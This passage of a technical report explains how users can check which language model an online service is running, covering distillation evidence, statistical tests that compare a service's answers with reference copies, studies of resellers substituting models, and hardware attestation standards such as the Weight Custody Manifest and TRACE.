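Evidence that one model was built from another doesn't show whether the developer had permission. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows companies to modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. Proof that Pangu came from Qwen would have contradicted Huawei's account of how it made Pangu, but wouldn't by itself have shown that Huawei lacked the right to use Qwen. According to the statement Willison reproduced, Cursor had Moonshot's permission and used Kimi through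 the hosting company Fireworks.

### Why distillation is harder to detect

A distilled model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights, so its hidden units don't line up with the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues therefore define a student and its teacher as independent if they started from separate random weights. Comparing the weights of DeepSeek's small model with those of other models should reveal its base, Qwen3 8B Base, but not its teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

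A student model's outputs may contain some evidence of its teacher, because distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by token-based fingerprints, found that distillation moved a Llama-based student measurably closer to its teacher. But this shift also makes the student's base model harder to identify. For five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the documented base ranked first for one and second for the other four.

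Similar answers are also weak evidence of deliberate distillation. Text written by popular chatbots is all over the web, so a company can train on a rival's answers without meaning to. A planted string is unlikely to help, because the student would learn it only if the teacher had produced it in an answer used for training. The student is more likely to learn a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that a service adds to all its text. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models learned such a pattern from watermarked text but lost it after further fine-tuning.

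## How can a user check which model an online service is running?

Suppose Alder also offers its model as an online service, and the hospital pays a reseller for access to "Alder 1.2". Alder's signature covers files on a server that the hospital can't access. If Alder has published the files, the hospital can download and verify its own copy, but that doesn't show which copy the service is using.

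A secure connection to the service's web address confirms only that the hospital has reached the company that controls that address. The company could still answer some or all requests with a cheaper model and charge for the expensive one. A snapshot name is also only the provider's promise about which model it runs. To check, the hospital can test the service's answers or ask for evidence from the hardware that produces them.

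### Comparing answers with a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy that runs the published weights. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the answers will vary even if the two models are identical. The test measures whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

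The test compares two answers position by position and counts the matching tokens. Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and one from each match at 9. The distance between the sources is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the models were identical, the three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance.

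In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few users would mind that difference.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, at either 16 or 32 bits. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. But Perplexity's answers were unusually similar to one another, which a change in the sampling settings could also cause, so the result doesn't prove that it had swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this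 conflict of interest.

A later method needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor typically generates 100 answers with the reference copy and finds where the service's answer ranks among them in likelihood (*DiFR*, 2025). If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The paper that introduced the method, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), warns that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Ordinary prompts that are each asked only once are harder to recognize.

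### Why an honest service can fail

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same type of GPU with six serving programs. They turned off random sampling, so each program always picked the most likely next token. One of DeepSeek's small models scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative. Most differences were far smaller. The causes included the programs' default settings and rounding differences from methods that speed up the computation.

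Even on one GPU, the same program can give different answers to the same prompt. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B did this with random sampling off, because of numerical variations in a default NVIDIA component. The hospital therefore can't identify the model just by comparing a hash of the service's answer with a hash of its own copy's answer.

Providers also quantize models, add system prompts and discourage repeated words, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for many of these choices. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. Most legitimate settings shift the likelihood of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that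 are still very unlikely. In the test of short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a service fails if more than 7 of its 200 answers are that unlikely.

Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm, tried this on 26 services that appeared honest from their documentation and a brief check. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any of them. The researchers also simulated services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught these simulated services.

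| Claimed model | Secret substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Doubling the number of requests raised the lowest detection rate for short answers from 33% to 62%. But it didn't help with long answers from the developer's copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Even when that model answered a quarter of the requests, the test detected it at most 7% of the time.

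One service openly adds its own system prompt, and the test also flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. Three services running 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B almost always passed. So a service can fail the test without being dishonest, or pass it with weights that differ from the published files.

### Testing resellers of closed models

Outsiders can't run models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra themselves because they don't have the weights, so they have to use another online service as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model might answer 1931 every time someone asks when a minor bridge opened, even if the right year is 1934, while other models give other years. The auditor collects hundreds of these stable answers from the reference service and checks whether a reseller's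 service repeats them.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference service's answers disagreed with its earlier ones 1.3% of the time. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. One reseller's answers disagreed with the reference 13.4% of the time, far above that limit.

In controlled trials, the method detected all 155 cases where a service substituted a model from the same or a cheaper price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. One audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Substitution was harder to detect when the service diverted only some requests to another model. In simulations, the share of requests diverted had to reach between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models, for two rounds of questions to detect the substitution 95% of the time.

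Fang and colleagues also found that when they varied prompts and settings, Gao's test raised false alarms in 29 of 30 honest cases, while their own test raised none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gao's test is designed to detect any change in a service's output, including one caused by a new system prompt.

Three studies of resellers used different tests, and all found mismatches:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
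|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 services on six platforms | 7 were inconsistent with the reference, 6 of them sold as Claude |
| Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* | Nine resellers' versions of GPT-5 | At three, a classifier recognized under half of the answers as GPT-5's, compared with 97% for the official service |
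| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 services from three unofficial resellers | 11 failed a fingerprint test |

The resellers in these studies were not chosen at random, so the results don't give a rate for the whole market, but they show that the problem can be serious. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a test of medical questions through Google's own service and only about 37% through the three resellers. They also found the addresses of 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers, so some published results may describe the wrong model.

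Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour doesn't show what caused it. Even a close match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. A reseller could also pass the test and switch models the next day. If the reference is Alder's own service, a match shows only that the reseller and Alder give similar answers, not which weights Alder is running.

### Hardware attestation step by step

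Hardware attestation can identify the weights themselves, but only if the provider cooperates. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection can extend to the GPU, with encryption on the link between the two chips. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains how a server inside such an environment can vouch for a model whose weights are secret. For Alder's service, the check would work like this:

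1. Alder starts its serving program in the protected environment. The processor measures the program as it loads, which means computing its hash.
2. The program loads the weights, hashes them and adds the result, 9c41…, to the evidence.
3. The hospital sends a new random number, so that Alder can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs the program's measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
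5. The hospital checks that the signatures lead back to the chip manufacturers. It then compares the measurement and the hash with the values it expects.

The processor measures the program, which in turn measures the weights. If Alder had written a program that always reported 9c41…, the signature would still be valid. The hospital would notice only because the processor's measurement of the program differed from that of the version reviewers had examined.

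The report also has to be tied to the answers. Otherwise Alder could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and answer its questions from another. To prevent this, the hospital's encrypted connection should end inside the protected environment, and the signed report should include the connection's key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and proposes a signed record for each answer, covering the model, the input and the system prompt. The server hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in every record.

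### Who the hospital still has to trust

The hospital no longer has to take the reseller's or the cloud company's word for which model is running. It still depends on several others:

- the chip manufacturers, which design the protection and certify the signing keys
- the people who wrote and reviewed the serving program, since a bug could make it report the wrong hash
- whoever published the expected values, because a match with the wrong hash is worthless
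- anyone with physical access to the machine

The last group includes the cloud company's staff. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on these chips.

### The cost of hashing the weights

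Hashing a large model delays startup. If the CPU checks the weights before copying them to the GPU, an attacker might also alter them between those two steps. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025), proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system does. Spoczynski and Melara write that this cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

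The estimate of "seconds" is plausible, since the connection the paper describes carries 32 gigabytes per second and moving the model to the GPU would take at least three seconds. The paper's claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte could hold only for weights already in GPU memory. The estimate of "minutes" is less certain, because the paper also estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The measurements for Sentry are firmer, but they come from much smaller models.

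Spoczynski and Melara say their design already hashes quickly, but tamper-proof attestation is not yet possible because it needs an Intel technology that extends the processor's protection to the GPU. Until that is available, the hospital would have to trust the machine's operator to report the GPU's result honestly.

### The Weight Custody Manifest and TRACE

Two open specifications from 2026 build on hardware attestation. Both originated at OPAQUE, a company that sells software for protected environments.

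The Weight Custody Manifest lets a producer send encrypted weights to a customer's servers and control which software can unlock them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. It is signed by both the producer and the custodian, which runs the service that releases the decryption key. The customer's server receives the key only after it produces an attestation report that matches the list. It must then renew its permission regularly or stop serving the model. The manifest can also link to an OMS signature.

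This mainly protects the producer. If the hospital ran Alder's model on its own servers, Alder would know that only approved software could unlock the weights. A customer of an online service would still need an attestation report from that service.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is closer to what such a customer needs. It defines a signed record of what an AI agent did. The record includes the model that ran, the environment, the type of data involved and the rules that were supposed to apply (Decipher, *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard*, 2026), as well as the tools the agent used (Poireault, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, 2026).

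| | Weight Custody Manifest | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Decide which software may unlock the weights | Record what ran and under which rules |
| Backers | OPAQUE | OPAQUE, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute; the Linux Foundation governs it, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work |
| Tests on real hardware | OPAQUE reports running the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers | None reported by Decipher or Poireault |

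The manifest's public demonstration is much weaker evidence than OPAQUE's own runs. It runs in one ordinary program and uses synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, it released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. All 91 accompanying checks passed, which shows that the rules work as written. However, the checks don't cover GPU signatures, and Siddique describes them as a self-test, not independent certification. Nobody has yet reported an independent test on real chips.

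TRACE's software library had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. That figure may include automated and repeat downloads, so it is a better measure of interest than of use.

### What a provider would have to publish

Suppose Alder has published safety test results for version 1.2, and the hospital wants to know whether the same model is answering its questions. It would need five things:

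| What Alder provides | What it has to contain |
|---|---|
| A signed release record | The name "Alder 1.2" and the hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template |
| A signed test report | The same hashes, the full system prompt, the sampling settings and the scores |
| The serving program | Source code, and build instructions that let outsiders reproduce its measurement |
| A live attestation report | The program's measurement, the hashes of the loaded files and system prompt, the settings and the hospital's random number |
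| A dated public log | Every version the service has used, including those that handle only some requests |

If the hashes in the live report match those in the test report, the hospital has linked the running model to the tested one. Leaving out any of the first four would break the link. Without the release record, for instance, the hospital would know that the service was running 9c41… but not that 9c41… was Alder 1.2. The log lets an investigator later determine which version the service was using on a given day.

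Alder could do all this without publishing its weights, but outsiders would then have to trust its test scores because they couldn't repeat the tests on the same files. *Attestable Audit* describes a solution in which an approved testing program runs the benchmark on the secret weights inside a protected environment and issues a signed certificate linking the weights' hash to the score. The hospital can then look for the same hash in the service's live report.

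Providers would also have to test the version they serve. If Alder ran its safety tests on 16-bit weights but served a 4-bit version, the hashes wouldn't match. Re-derivation could link the two versions, but only new tests would show whether the 4-bit one is as safe.
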